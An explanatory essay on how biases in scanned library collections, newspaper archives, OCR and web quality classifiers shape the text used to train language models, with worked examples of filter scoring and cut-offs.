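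Riddell and Bassett (2019), in *What Library Digitization Leaves Out*, tested this using 1836 and 1838, two years for which scholars have listed every new novel published in the British Isles. They took all 94 novels from 1838 and a random 32 of the 90 from 1836. They then searched the Internet Archive, HathiTrust (a shared archive of scanned library books), Google Books and the British Library for a complete scan of each first edition, including all three volumes if the novel came out in three.

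| Author and format | Published | Scanned | Share scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, single volume | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Woman, several volumes | 22 | 20 | 91% |
| Man, single volume | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Man, several volumes | 44 | 42 | 95% |
| Unknown gender, single volume | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Unknown gender, several volumes | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| All novels | 126 | 106 | 84% |

Among authors of known gender, women wrote 50 of the 114 published novels, or 44%. They wrote 39 of the 98 scanned ones, or 40%. Scanning kept 78% of women's novels and 92% of men's.

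The sample is small. If libraries had scanned seven more of the women's novels, women's share of the scanned books would have matched their share of the published ones. Riddell and Bassett fitted a statistical model to account for the small sample and found a 99% probability that multivolume novels by men have a higher scanning rate than single-volume novels by women. But those two groups differ in format as well as the author's gender.

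Format accounts for part of the gap. Publishing in several volumes carried more prestige, and 69% of the men's novels came out that way, compared with 44% of the women's. If women had used the two formats in the same proportions as men, and each format had kept its own scanning rate, about 84% of the women's novels would have scans, and the gap would shrink from 14 percentage points to between 8 and 9.

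It isn't clear what caused the rest. Anecdotally, libraries scanned whole shelves rather than picking individual books, which leaves little room for bias against particular authors. Riddell and Bassett found no sign that gender affected whether a single-volume novel had a scan at the British Library, which should have received every novel. They suspect that earlier collecting played a part. An American library could scan a London novel only if someone had earlier judged it worth shipping across the Atlantic.

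Riddell and Bassett looked for British Library scans of 37 multivolume novels from 1836 and found none. They calculated a 1 in 13,000 probability of this happening by chance and had no explanation for it. Scans from other libraries evidently filled most of the gap, so a researcher who used only the British Library's scans would get a very different picture of which novels survive.

An overall average can be a misleading baseline for a single genre. Women wrote 44% of these novels but only about 10% of the Library of Congress's 19th-century books of all kinds. An auditor who used the 10% figure as the baseline would conclude that women were heavily over-represented in the scanned fiction, even though scanning had reduced their share.

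The results cover first editions of novels from two years, so they can't settle the longer dispute over women's share of the fiction in HathiTrust. Not every later selection reduces women's share. *Reassembling the English novel, 1789-1919* (2018) counts the novels that three publishers of classics still had in print in the late 2010s. Of those first published between 1789 and 1810, 28 were by women and 10 by men.

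Most current training mixes contain few books, so a four-point difference among old novels will hardly affect them. But some specialized models are trained almost entirely on scanned books. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text, 97.68% of which came from Harvard Library's scanned collections. Books that Harvard's librarians declined to buy could therefore appear only in the remaining 2.32%.

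### The politics of scanned newspapers

Newspapers are harder to study than novels because nobody has a complete list of what Britain printed. In *Whose news?*, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) used the closest substitute, the directories that Charles Mitchell published for Victorian advertisers from 1846. A typical entry gives a newspaper's price, district and stated politics. The team scanned the directories into a database and matched the entries with about 1,600 titles in the 2021 version of the British Newspaper Archive, a commercial collection built from the British Library's holdings. They call this an environmental scan because it compares a collection with the wider body of newspapers it came from.

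Only about 20% of British newspaper titles had a digital version by 2021, and the share was lower for London papers than for provincial ones. Liberal papers were over-represented by roughly 10 percentage points for almost the whole period, and Conservative papers by less. The under-represented papers were mostly those that called themselves Neutral or Independent, whose shares were generally about 5 points too low. Together, these papers were the largest group by the 1890s, so the digitised archive makes the Victorian press look more attached to political parties than it was.

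Beelen and colleagues compare the archive with three possible standards of fairness: the directories, an equal split in which each political group has the same number of titles, and a compromise that gives small groups extra weight. They measure the mismatch with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages two distributions and measures how far each one is from that average. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. A collection that is 10% Liberal and 90% Conservative would score about 0.15 against an equal split.

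The choice of standard matters most for Radical papers, a category that includes labour and socialist titles. The archive shows no bias against them when measured against the directories, because there were so few. By the other two standards they are under-represented, increasingly so after the 1870s. Working-class people were most of the population, but few papers expressed their point of view, so even a perfectly proportional archive would contain little of it. Trouillot would say this silence arose when the sources were made, so more scanning can't fix it.

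Mitchell's directories also left out several suffragette publications that the archive now includes as newspapers. They list titles but not how many issues of each were printed, so the comparison can't show how much text is missing.

These imbalances affect what the archive's text is about. Beelen and colleagues found that Liberal newspapers stood out for words such as "miner" and "public", Conservative newspapers for "gentry" and "earl", and Neutral newspapers for the vocabulary of sport. A model trained on the archive would probably get too much text about party politics and too little about sport.

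The imbalance also depends on when someone downloaded the collection. Early scanning projects served academic researchers, and curators chose long-running, serious papers, most of which supported a party. After about a third of the titles had been added, selection shifted sharply toward Neutral papers, as the archive began to serve people researching their families and towns. Political bias generally fell as the archive grew. But the early collections still circulate as separate datasets, and their providers don't warn users about the difference.

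### Turning scans into text

Optical character recognition (OCR) software has to turn a scanned page into text before a model can learn from it, and the software makes more mistakes on some newspapers than on others. Beelen and colleagues noticed this by accident when they examined their lists of distinctive words. OCR errors made up 42.5% of the list for Liberal papers, 13% for Neutral papers and 1.5% for Conservative papers. They also made up 38% of the distinctive words for papers costing a penny or less, but under 1% for more expensive papers. Cheap paper and ink may be the reason.

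Those percentages overstate the errors in ordinary text, because a garbled word that appears mainly in one group of papers is distinctive by definition. Still, the archive overrepresents Liberal papers, and the errors partly offset this because more of the words in those papers are unreadable. A pretraining pipeline could widen the gap in readability, since rules that remove pages with too many symbols or too few common words would probably remove badly recognized pages most often.

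*A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (2026) found that Black newspapers are under-represented in the benchmarks researchers use to test OCR software. It attributes this partly to training data that lacks historical typefaces, scoring methods that ignore page layout, and the exclusion of community archives from evaluation. A developer could therefore choose software with an excellent benchmark score and still get poor text from Black newspapers.

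Newer AI models can make a different kind of mistake. In a test the survey describes, GPT-4o transcribed Russian manuscripts from the 18th and 19th centuries, and 59% of its errors were insertions of characters from the wrong period. The result looked suitably old but didn't match the page. A quality filter might catch a page of garbled symbols, but it would have much more trouble catching a plausible but wrong transcription.

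## What Google Books and library collections can stand for

Researchers have used word counts from scanned books as evidence of how attitudes to individuality, gender and city life have changed. How well the counts support such claims depends on what the collection contains and what the claim is about. A library that owns one copy of every title is decent evidence of what publishers issued but much weaker evidence of what people read, because a bestseller counts no more than a book hardly anyone bought.

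The literary historian Ted Underwood, in *Distant reading and the blurry edges of genre* and other posts on his blog, recommends testing each claim on collections with different contents. He compared 773 hand-picked first editions of fiction with 47,549 library volumes that included reprints, so popular books counted many times. The balance between words that entered English before and after the Norman Conquest changed over time in nearly the same way in both collections. Counting popular books more than once made almost no difference to that result, but it can matter a great deal for other questions.

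### Each title counts once

*Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2017) examines the word counts that Google published in 2009 and 2012. The 2012 version covers 8 million books, largely from university libraries, and contains half a trillion words in English alone. Each book counts once, apart from reprints and new editions.

This has odd effects. The name "Frodo" appears in the fiction counts in the mid-1950s and then mostly declines, although millions of people went on to read *The Lord of the Rings*. By contrast, Lanny Budd is the hero of 11 novels that Upton Sinclair published between 1940 and 1953, and "Lanny" is more common than "Hitler" in the 2012 fiction counts for most of the Second World War.

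To find such cases, Pechenick and colleagues compared decades using Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure that Beelen and colleagues applied to the politics of Victorian newspapers. The divergence between two decades is a sum over words, so the researchers could rank words by how much each contributed. If m is a word's average share of the text in the two decades, and r is its smaller share divided by m, the word contributes

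m × ½ × [r log₂ r + (2 − r) log₂ (2 − r)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Lanny" rises from 0 to 20 uses per million words between the 1930s and the 1940s, while "war" rises from 200 to 220. For "Lanny", m is 10 per million and r is 0, so the factor multiplying m is 1 and the contribution is 10 millionths. For "war", m is 210 per million and r is about 0.95, so the contribution is about 0.34 millionths. Both words gained 20 uses per million, but "Lanny" contributes about 29 times as much. In the real fiction counts, "Lanny" made the second-largest contribution to the difference between those decades, after quotation marks, and "Hitler" came 13th.

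The same ranking can also reveal scanning errors. In the general English counts, a fall in the word "fame" contributed most to the change between the 1800s and the 1810s. Older books printed the letter s in a long form that looks like an f, so the software had misread "same" as "fame".

### Why scientific writing distorts the counts

The general English counts also include more scientific writing as the 20th century goes on. "Figure" with a capital overtook "figure" during the 1960s. Scientific authors capitalize the word whenever they refer to a numbered chart, which novelists rarely do. Opening and closing parentheses made the two largest contributions to the change in the counts between the 1950s and the 1980s. Another 19 of the top 30 contributions came from then-recent years such as 1975, which authors write when they cite each other's work.

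Even the 2009 collection labeled "English Fiction" seems to have included medical journals, since "patients", "drug" and "therapy" were among the words whose frequency had risen most by the 1980s. The 2012 fiction collection is the only one of the English collections that Pechenick and colleagues found largely free of professional writing.

The growing share of science in the collection undermines at least one well-known claim, that our culture forgets the past more quickly than it used to. Earlier researchers drew this conclusion because mentions of any given year now fade faster. Scientists tend to cite recent papers, so more science in the collection could produce the same pattern even if everyone's memory stayed the same. In the 2012 fiction counts, the peaks in mentions of each year don't keep rising as they do in the general collection.

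The critique's weakness is that Pechenick and colleagues never measured how much of the collection is scientific. For copyright reasons, the public data don't identify the books, so the researchers had to infer the change in the collection from its vocabulary. Their evidence for a large shift is strong, but it isn't enough to calculate a correction.

### Did women's share of fiction halve?

Studying fiction separately avoids the problem with scientific writing, but researchers still have to ask which novels the libraries bought. In *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018) studied 104,000 works of fiction, mostly from HathiTrust, and inferred authors' gender from first names. Women wrote roughly half of the titles from around 1850 but about a quarter of those from around 1950.

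This is surprising because women's share of HathiTrust's other books, mostly nonfiction, rose over much of the same period. Underwood and colleagues find two existing explanations plausible. Men may have moved into novel writing as it gained status, and women who might once have written novels may have found other careers open to them.

The decline in women authors also means that a collection of novels will contain less description of women. In books by men, only a quarter to a third of the words that describe characters are about women, while in books by women the split is almost equal.

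Underwood and colleagues tested whether university libraries had caused the decline by buying fewer of women's novels. They used *Publishers Weekly*, an American trade magazine that has listed new books since 1873, sampling the fiction it listed in each of four years and working out the authors' gender by hand. HathiTrust held only 56% of those works, so the sample included much fiction that the libraries lacked. If the libraries' choices had created the trend, the decline should have been smaller in this wider sample. It was, if anything, larger, although the samples were small and the margins of error wide.

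They found that women's share of the magazine's annual bestseller lists also fell between the first half of the 20th century and the period from 1950 to 1970.

### The missing romances

Underwood repeated the finding in a 2019 book, and Bode challenged it in *Why You Can't Model Away Bias* (2020). *Romance and Quantitative Literary Studies* (2023), a post on a romance fiction blog, quotes at length her main objection, that *Publishers Weekly* may have the same gap as the libraries. The magazine listed almost no books from Mills and Boon, which Bode describes as the most prominent and prolific publisher of popular romance in the 20th century. Women wrote most romance novels, and Bode places the genre's heyday between the 1950s and the 1970s, when the decline in Underwood's figures was steepest.

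Suppose a list of one year's fiction has 1,000 novels, 250 of them by women, but omits 300 romances, 270 of them by women. Women's share is 25% on the list, but 40% (520 of 1,300) when the romances are included. A second list with the same gap would also give 25%, and the agreement would seem to confirm the wrong figure.

To see how much romance might matter, Bode redrew Underwood's graph using figures on Australian women's novels from 1945 to 2000. If British and American women wrote romance at similar rates, women's share of fiction would have stayed close to its 1900 level from the 1940s to the 1960s, then dipped in the 1970s, but by less than Underwood reported.

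Bode doesn't claim this is what happened. She offers the Australian figures as one more sample and argues that no number of samples can rule out a bias they all share.

The blog post raises two doubts about her argument. First, *Publishers Weekly* is American, and Harlequin published Mills and Boon's novels in North America, so a search for the British name might miss them. Second, Americans usually date the new era of popular romance from a novel published in 1972, which is late for a heyday that began in the 1950s. A count of Harlequin titles in the magazine's listings would do much to settle the first doubt.

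The Australian figures start in 1945, after most of the fall from a half to a quarter had happened. Romance could account for much of the later decline, but these figures give no reason to doubt the decline in the second half of the 19th century.

### Seven lists from one library

In *NovelTM Datasets for English-Language Fiction, 1700-2009*, Underwood, Kimutis and Witte responded to an earlier round of Bode's criticism, so they don't discuss romance. They made seven lists from 210,305 volumes of fiction in HathiTrust. One is a random sample of titles, another favors books that publishers reprinted soon after they first appeared, and a third has equal numbers of male and female authors. The lists are meant to let researchers test whether a claim holds across different selections of fiction.

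Women's share of titles fell in much the same way on each list where it was measured. Between 1870 and 1950, it was slightly lower on the list that favors reprinted books, which suggests that publishers and librarians were a little more likely to reprint and buy men's books, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The decline also appeared among American and British authors separately.

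These lists rule out three explanations for the decline: duplicate copies, a focus on famous novels, and errors by the software that identified the fiction. But every list came from HathiTrust, so comparing them can't show what HathiTrust lacks, which was Bode's complaint.

The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Underwood and his co-authors say that HathiTrust holds a little more than half of the 19th-century fiction in *Publishers Weekly* and less than a quarter of the 20th-century fiction. They add that their lists neglect pulp magazines, and that including children's books would probably make the recovery in women's share after 1970 much steeper. Bode also uses computers to study literature, but she disagrees about what researchers should do before they start counting. Underwood's side thinks enough trends have survived such tests that skeptics should now share the burden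 of proof, and the romance argument seems like a fair attempt to do so.

Gaps in a collection affect some claims less than others. The same study tracked a group of words for concrete physical description, which roughly doubled in frequency over the 19th century. The rise looked almost identical in the random list, the gender-balanced list and a list of the most reprinted books. If most kinds of novel changed in the same direction, nearly any mixture of them will show the change. Women's share of authors is more sensitive to gaps, because adding or removing a genre that women dominate changes that share directly.

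Bode's alternative is to document one well-defined collection thoroughly. *Katherine Bode, A World of Fiction*, Laura McGrath's review in Post45, describes the resulting collection of about 9,200 long works of fiction from 19th-century Australian newspapers. Bode recorded each author's gender and, separately, the gender readers would have inferred from the name in the newspaper, so George Eliot is listed as a woman in one column and a man in the other. Most of the works had appeared anonymously, so an analysis based on the printed names would have left out most of the collection.

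### A classifier for literary prestige

The studies so far are about which books reached the library. In *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, Underwood and Sellers (2016) asked whether the wording of library books could predict which ones had attracted critics' attention. Their method closely resembles the one developers now use to build quality filters.

They collected 360 volumes of poetry, nearly all from between 1820 and 1919, that prominent British and American magazines had reviewed or, in a few cases, published. They used 14 magazines and favored selective ones, though the *Atlantic* alone supplied 122 of the volumes. They counted hostile reviews the same as kind ones, because even a bad review meant that an editor had thought the book worth noticing. For comparison, they took 360 random volumes of poetry from HathiTrust with a similar spread of dates, leaving out any author in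 the reviewed group.

The classifier received only the frequencies of the 3,200 most common words. It gave each word a positive or negative weight and combined the weighted frequencies into a probability that a magazine had reviewed the volume. Underwood and Sellers trained 636 versions, each without one author's books, and used each version to score the books left out of its training, so that the classifier couldn't rely on recognizing particular poets.

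| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| All volumes | 77.5% |
| All volumes, allowing for publication date | 79.2% |
| Trained on one quarter-century, tested on the whole period (average) | 76.8% |
| Volumes published before 1840 | 66.7% |
| American and Canadian authors | 83.5% |
| British and Irish authors | 74.7% |
| Literature scholars judging single pages | 64% |

Guessing would get 50%. The comparison with the scholars isn't quite fair, since they saw one page at a time and the classifier had the whole book.

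One set of weights worked for the whole century, from Byron to T. S. Eliot, although Underwood and Sellers had expected critics' standards to change quickly and planned to train a new model for every 20 years. Concrete, gloomy words such as "hollow", "blind" and "bitter" raised a volume's score, while uplifting or patriotic words, "homes" and the first-person plural lowered it. The volumes with the lowest scores were mostly religious or political verse meant to inspire.

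They also checked for the kind of bias people worry about in filters. Women wrote about a quarter of the volumes, but their share was about the same in the reviewed and random groups, and the classifier was equally accurate for men and women. Its accuracy did vary by nationality. The random volumes came mainly from American libraries, which hold many obscure books from San Francisco or Cincinnati and fewer from Leeds. Nationality therefore probably accounted for part of the difference between the two groups, and the classifier may have learned some of that along with the magazines' taste.

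A developer could turn this into a quality filter by replacing the reviewed poems with a reference set and the random volumes with a sample of the pool. That makes the study a useful warning, because the classifier's accuracy measures how well it recognizes books that got reviewed. Underwood and Sellers say it doesn't judge quality, though its scores agreed weakly with how favorable the reviews were. In a separate test with 20th-century books, Underwood got 83% accuracy by using only works reviewed in little magazines, which were small literary journals. The narrower set of examples was easier to recognize, but that doesn't make it a better standard of writing.

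At 77.5% accuracy, the classifier put about 160 of the 720 volumes in the wrong group, and these were often the most interesting cases for a literary historian. But a filter with the same error rate would have discarded every reviewed volume it mistook for an obscure one.

### Canon and archive

Underwood and Sellers used magazine reviews to define prestige, but other researchers have used prizes, sales or critics' lists. *Canon/Archive*, a Stanford Literary Lab pamphlet by Algee-Hewitt, Allison and colleagues (2016), compares the form of writing in the canon with that in the archive, its term for all the published literature that survives in libraries and elsewhere. According to Underwood and Sellers, that project also found that the verbal differences between prominent and obscure authors stayed stable over long periods, even though it based prestige on the judgments of 20th-century critics.

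*Popularity/Prestige* (Porter, 2018), a follow-up from the same lab, argues that a work can enter the canon because many people read it or because a small elite prizes it. These are often different books. Underwood and Sellers cite a comparison that found little overlap between 20th-century bestsellers and the novels that various groups of critics had selected.

A developer who asks for "books" as examples of good writing could therefore get any of three quite different collections. A random sample of a research library represents the archive, including its forgotten sermons and patriotic verse. A set of prizewinners represents elite taste. Books3, with its many romances and mysteries, is closer to what sells. Classifiers trained on each would probably give high scores to different writing, even though the documentation might describe all three collections the same way.

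The canon may also differ from the archive in timing. In the test with words for concrete description, the most reprinted books were often slightly ahead of the rest during the 19th century, so a historian who treated them as typical would date the change a little too early.

### Which lessons apply to web filters

Klein, in *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?*, discusses the gaps in HathiTrust, Bode's critique and GPT-3's quality filter together, as examples of how unequal power shapes collections of text. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the filter's biases came from libraries. Two collections can have similar biases because similar people built them, even if no text passed from one to the other. To show that the biases came from libraries, someone would have to trace particular books from a library into a reference set and measure their effect on the filter's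 scores.

Bode's point about shared gaps applies almost unchanged to the web. C4, FineWeb and DCLM's pool all come from Common Crawl, so none of them can be used to find what its crawler missed. If an auditor finds similar proportions of some group's writing in all three, that agreement doesn't show that the figure is reliable. The auditor needs a source compiled in another way, such as a directory of local newspapers or a hosting company's list of blogs.

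Pretraining corpora have a modified form of the one-copy problem. Deduplication removes most evidence of how often people copied a page, just as a library catalog doesn't show how many copies of a novel people bought. Olmo 3's developers then repeated the top-scoring pages up to seven times. Those pages count for more because a classifier scored them highly, whether or not anyone had read them. A large website can also affect a corpus as Upton Sinclair affected the fiction counts, by contributing many pages in a similar style.

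Underwood's best defense of imperfect collections is much less useful for auditing filters. He points out that if a library's gaps stay roughly constant, they mostly cancel out when a researcher studies change over time. But an auditor usually wants to know something like whether a filter keeps less of one group's writing than another's today. That comparison involves no earlier period, so the gaps don't cancel out.

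The complaint about scientific writing doesn't transfer easily to pretraining data either. A corpus with too much science can't support a claim about what ordinary people were thinking, but a developer may want a model that knows a lot of science. Such a corpus is misleading only if someone presents it as a sample of how people write. The preference of 19th-century magazines for gloomy writing probably has no counterpart in pretraining data, because encyclopedia articles and forum answers have no reason to be gloomy.

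Auditors of filters also have a large advantage over historians when developers publish their pool and classifier, because anyone can then read a random sample of the rejected pages and run them through the classifier again with a different reference set. Historians cannot examine the novels that an American library decided not to buy in 1838 if no other library kept them.

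## Training the classifier and setting the cut-off

After choosing a reference set, a developer has to turn pages into numbers, train the classifier and decide how many of the top-ranked pages to keep.

### From a page to a score

A classifier works on numbers, so developers first convert each document into numerical features. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes sorting words into a fixed number of slots and counting the words in each. DCLM's developers used fastText, a small and very fast text classifier, on single words and pairs of neighboring words. According to *DataComp-LM*, adding the pairs raised the average score on the core tasks from 40.0 to 41.0. Some developers instead use a neural network to convert each document into a few hundred numbers, which are similar for documents with similar content.

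Word-based features capture almost nothing about how the parts of a document connect. DCLM's classifier reduces the nurse's post about peaches to little more than counts of words and word pairs, such as "jars" and "I always".

Training requires reference documents and documents from the pool to be filtered. For their copy of GPT-3's filter, Gururangan and colleagues took 80 million words from each of the three reference sources and 240 million from Common Crawl. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until reference documents tend to score near 1 and pool documents near 0. The pool documents are a random sample of the web that nobody has checked for quality. Some are excellent, but the classifier still learns to give lower scores to text with features typical of the sample.

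The finished copy classified 91.7% of new documents correctly, but a more accurate classifier doesn't always choose better training data. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a classifier trained to separate benchmark questions from web pages was right 99.5% of the time, and models trained on the pages it chose averaged 59.7 on ten benchmarks. Another classifier had to pick out the tenth of web pages most similar to the questions. It was right only 75.6% of the time, but models trained on its choices averaged 62.3. The researchers suspect that the harder task forced it to learn more useful features.

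When its training examples are easy to tell apart, a classifier may rely on superficial differences such as length. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on OpenOrca, a collection of questions with machine-written answers, gave short documents higher scores because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages. The bias went away only when they matched the lengths of the documents sampled from the pool to those in OpenOrca.

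*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined odd cases from a classifier trained on DCLM's examples. The page with the highest score was a short item about a fashion label that had set aside $10,000 for medical supplies. The researchers suspect that the classifier learned to treat the news article format as a sign of low quality, because the pool contained news and the reference set was all questions and answers.

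It is also easier for a classifier to separate two sets of documents than to rank the documents that fall between them. Reflection had a language model compare about 100 documents in pairs to produce a ranking, then checked how well several classifiers reproduced it. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives rank correlations (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none) of 0.017 for DCLM's classifier, 0.371 for FineWeb-Edu's and 0.878 for Reflection's own. Reflection's classifier had an advantage because Reflection also configured the language model that compared the documents, but DCLM's classifier, which many open projects rely on, showed almost no agreement with the ranking.

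To keep the top 10% of pages, for example, the developer scores a sample of the pool and estimates the cut-off from it. Only the order of the scores affects which pages are kept. If every score were halved, the cut-off would halve too, and the filter would keep the same pages.

### Why an ideal classifier ranks by a ratio

A page scores well only partly because it resembles the reference set. A short derivation explains the rest.

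Let R(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the reference set, and P(x) the probability of drawing it from the pool. If the training data contain equal numbers from each, an ideal classifier's score is the probability that x came from the reference set:

s(x) = ½R(x) ÷ (½R(x) + ½P(x)) = R(x) ÷ (R(x) + P(x))

Write r for the ratio R(x) ÷ P(x), and divide the top and bottom by P(x):

s = r ÷ (r + 1)

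The score always rises with r, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by r. With nine times as many pool documents in the training data, the score would be r ÷ (r + 9). Every score would fall, but the order would stay the same.

A page can therefore get a high score because it is likely under the reference set, unlikely under the pool, or both. In the invented example below, the classifier can recognize three kinds of document but can't distinguish documents of the same kind.

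| Kind of document | Share of reference set | Share of pool | Ratio | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked answers | 40% | 1% | 40 | 0.98 |
| News reports | 30% | 9% | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| Personal posts | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.25 |

News reports and personal posts are equally common in the reference set. The news reports score three times as high only because the pool has fewer of them. The nurse's post could lose points for the same reason, since so many other people online write the way she does. Adding a few personal posts to the reference set wouldn't help much, because they would have to make up 90% of it to score 0.5.

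Real classifiers only approximate this. They see word counts or a summary of the content, and they have to estimate both probabilities from samples.

### The Apple and Oxford study

Nait Saada and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, tested how this kind of ranking affects a model. Their pool was RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. They built classifiers from several reference sets, including OpenOrca, DCLM's mix of OpenHermes and ELI5, KnowledgePile (knowledge-heavy web pages), mathematical pages, and the school science questions in ARC-Easy. For each classifier, they kept different shares of the pool and trained models with 350 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens. They always kept enough text to train without repeating any, so repetition can't explain the results.

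Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter. With the mathematical reference set, however, accuracy fell again at the strictest settings, probably because the selected text had become too specialized. Using ARC-Easy's own questions as the reference set worked best, as one would expect.

They then measured each model's loss on its reference set, meaning how badly it predicted those documents. If filtering selected text like the reference set, the loss should have fallen steadily as the filter tightened. That happened only when ARC-Easy was the reference set. For the others, the loss fell at first and then rose. At the strictest settings with OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, the models predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool did.

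Their explanation is that the filter also filters its own examples. Suppose the developer keeps a fraction k of the pool, made up of every document whose ratio is at least t. A kept document's share of the new training text is P(x) ÷ k, and since P(x) = R(x) ÷ r(x), this is the same as

R(x) ÷ (k × r(x)) if r(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

The kept documents resemble a reweighted reference set with part of it missing. In the example with three kinds of document, keeping the top 1% of the pool leaves only worked answers, so the training data contains nothing like the other 60% of the reference set. Keeping the top 10% gives 90% news reports and 10% worked answers, which doesn't look much like the reference set either.

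To test the explanation, they divided KnowledgePile's documents into ten groups by score. As the filter tightened, models steadily improved at predicting the highest-scoring group and got sharply worse at predicting the lowest. Averaging over all ten groups produces the U-shaped curve. The highest-scoring documents were also the most similar to ARC-Easy, which explains how a model could improve on ARC-Easy while getting worse at predicting the reference set as a whole.

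They also compared the filter with importance sampling, which is meant to select web text in the same proportions as the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, models trained on the importance-sampled text predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the filtered text, but did worse on the benchmark.

Another experiment used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool as a new, much larger reference set. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1%. Training a second classifier on the set and keeping the top 1% of what it selected gave a score of 53.8%. So even with an unlimited supply of "good" text, training on a filtered selection can beat training on the good text itself.

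The study proposes a test of whether the classifier's ranking measures quality. If clean text is better, a model trained on it should predict even dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text. This mostly held for web pages with shuffled words, where training on less shuffled pages helped models predict more heavily shuffled ones. The classifier's ranking didn't follow this pattern, and with OpenOrca as the reference set, text from the middle of the ranking did better on the test than either the top 5% or the bottom 30%.

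The models were small, and most of the evidence comes from one easy benchmark. But the ratio argument doesn't depend on model size, and it makes the U shape much less surprising. The study recommends using filters mainly to remove bad text and warns against using them to select a tiny "golden" subset.

### How a strict cut-off widens a small gap

A strict cut-off can also turn a slight difference between groups of writers into a large one. Suppose two groups contribute equal numbers of pages, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, but their averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations. This gap is invented, though audits of real writers have found gaps too. With a gap this small, a random page from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random page from the other only 58% of the time.

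| Share of all pages kept | Kept from higher-scoring group | Kept from lower-scoring group | Ratio of the two rates | Lower group's share of kept pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 44% | 1.3 | 44% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 7.4% | 1.7 | 37% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 2.2 | 31% |

To keep the top tenth overall, the cut-off must be about 1.30 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two groups' averages. That is 1.15 above one group's average and 1.45 above the other's. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, the filter keeps 12.6% of the first group and 7.4% of the second.

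The gap widens at higher scores because the lower-scoring group's curve falls faster. At a score x standard deviations above the midpoint, the higher-scoring group has e^(0.3x) times as many pages as the other. The groups have the same number of pages at the midpoint, but at 2.35 standard deviations above it, roughly where the top 1% begins, the higher-scoring group has twice as many.

For a strict filter, the ratio is a better measure than the difference in percentage points. The difference shrinks from 12 points to 5 to less than 1 as the filter tightens, so an auditor who reported it would get the impression that the disparity was easing, even though the lower-scoring group's share of the training text keeps falling.

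Real scores may not follow bell curves of equal width. If scores varied much more in the group with the lower average, a very strict cut-off could keep a larger share of that group's documents than of the other's. An auditor therefore has to measure retention rates at the cut-off the developer used.

### GPT-3's random rule

For GPT-3, OpenAI used a random cut-off for each page instead of a fixed one. It drew a number from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 and kept the page if the number exceeded one minus the page's score. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI did this to take mostly high-scoring pages while still including some unlike the reference set.

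The rule is easy to misread. A textbook Pareto draw is never below 1, so it would exceed one minus any score above zero, and the filter would keep practically everything. But the formula uses a function from numpy, a Python library for numerical work, whose draws start at 0. The probability that such a draw exceeds y is (1 + y)^−9. Putting in y = 1 − s gives the chance of keeping a page with score s:

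chance kept = (2 − s)^−9

| Score | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 64% |
| 0.80 | 19% |
| 0.45 | 2% |
| 0.00 | 0.2% |

Unlike a fixed cut-off, the rule gives every page some chance of being kept, but it is otherwise harsh. It discards even a page with a fairly high score of 0.80 four times out of five, and a page with a score of 0.45 is only a tenth as likely to be kept.

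Randomness also protects large sites better than small ones. If every page scored 0.45, a site with 500 pages would keep about ten of them, while a blogger with 20 pages would have about a two-in-three chance of losing them all.

OpenAI chose the parameter to match the scores its classifier gave to WebText, its collection of pages linked from Reddit. Filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of the original. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open collection of training text, used the same rule with its own classifier. A parameter of 9 would have kept 6% of its web pages, so the same setting isn't always equally strict. Its developers chose 3, which kept 24%, to get the amount of text they wanted.

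*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested several filter settings by training 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text. As Mohri and colleagues summarize, the study found that aggressive filtering can hurt performance. Its proposed explanation was Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it.

### How developers choose the cut-off now

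Developers now usually try several cut-offs and compare the trained models, rather than choosing one only to get the right amount of text. *FLUX* describes a filter that keeps a page if either of two classifiers approves it. Its developers tried five pairs of cut-offs on 100 billion tokens. The pairs kept between 26% and 33% of the text, and the developers chose the one with the best benchmark scores, which kept 26.9%.

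The evidence for that choice is weak. All five overall scores are between 50.1 and 50.7, a spread that chance could easily produce. The pair that kept 26.4% also scored lower than the winner by more than half of that spread, so the amount of text kept can't have been the main cause of the difference.

Filters that select quite different documents can produce models with similar benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compared DCLM's classifier with one aimed at a wide range of benchmarks. The resulting models performed almost identically, but only 32% of the documents in the classifiers' top-scoring tenths were the same. Many writers whose work falls below one filter's cut-off would therefore have passed the other's, with no measurable harm to the model.

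The right cut-off also depends on how much computation the developer has. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) made this argument for models that link images and text, and criticized earlier filters whose cut-offs were set without considering the training budget. A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it, and the model learns less from each repetition.

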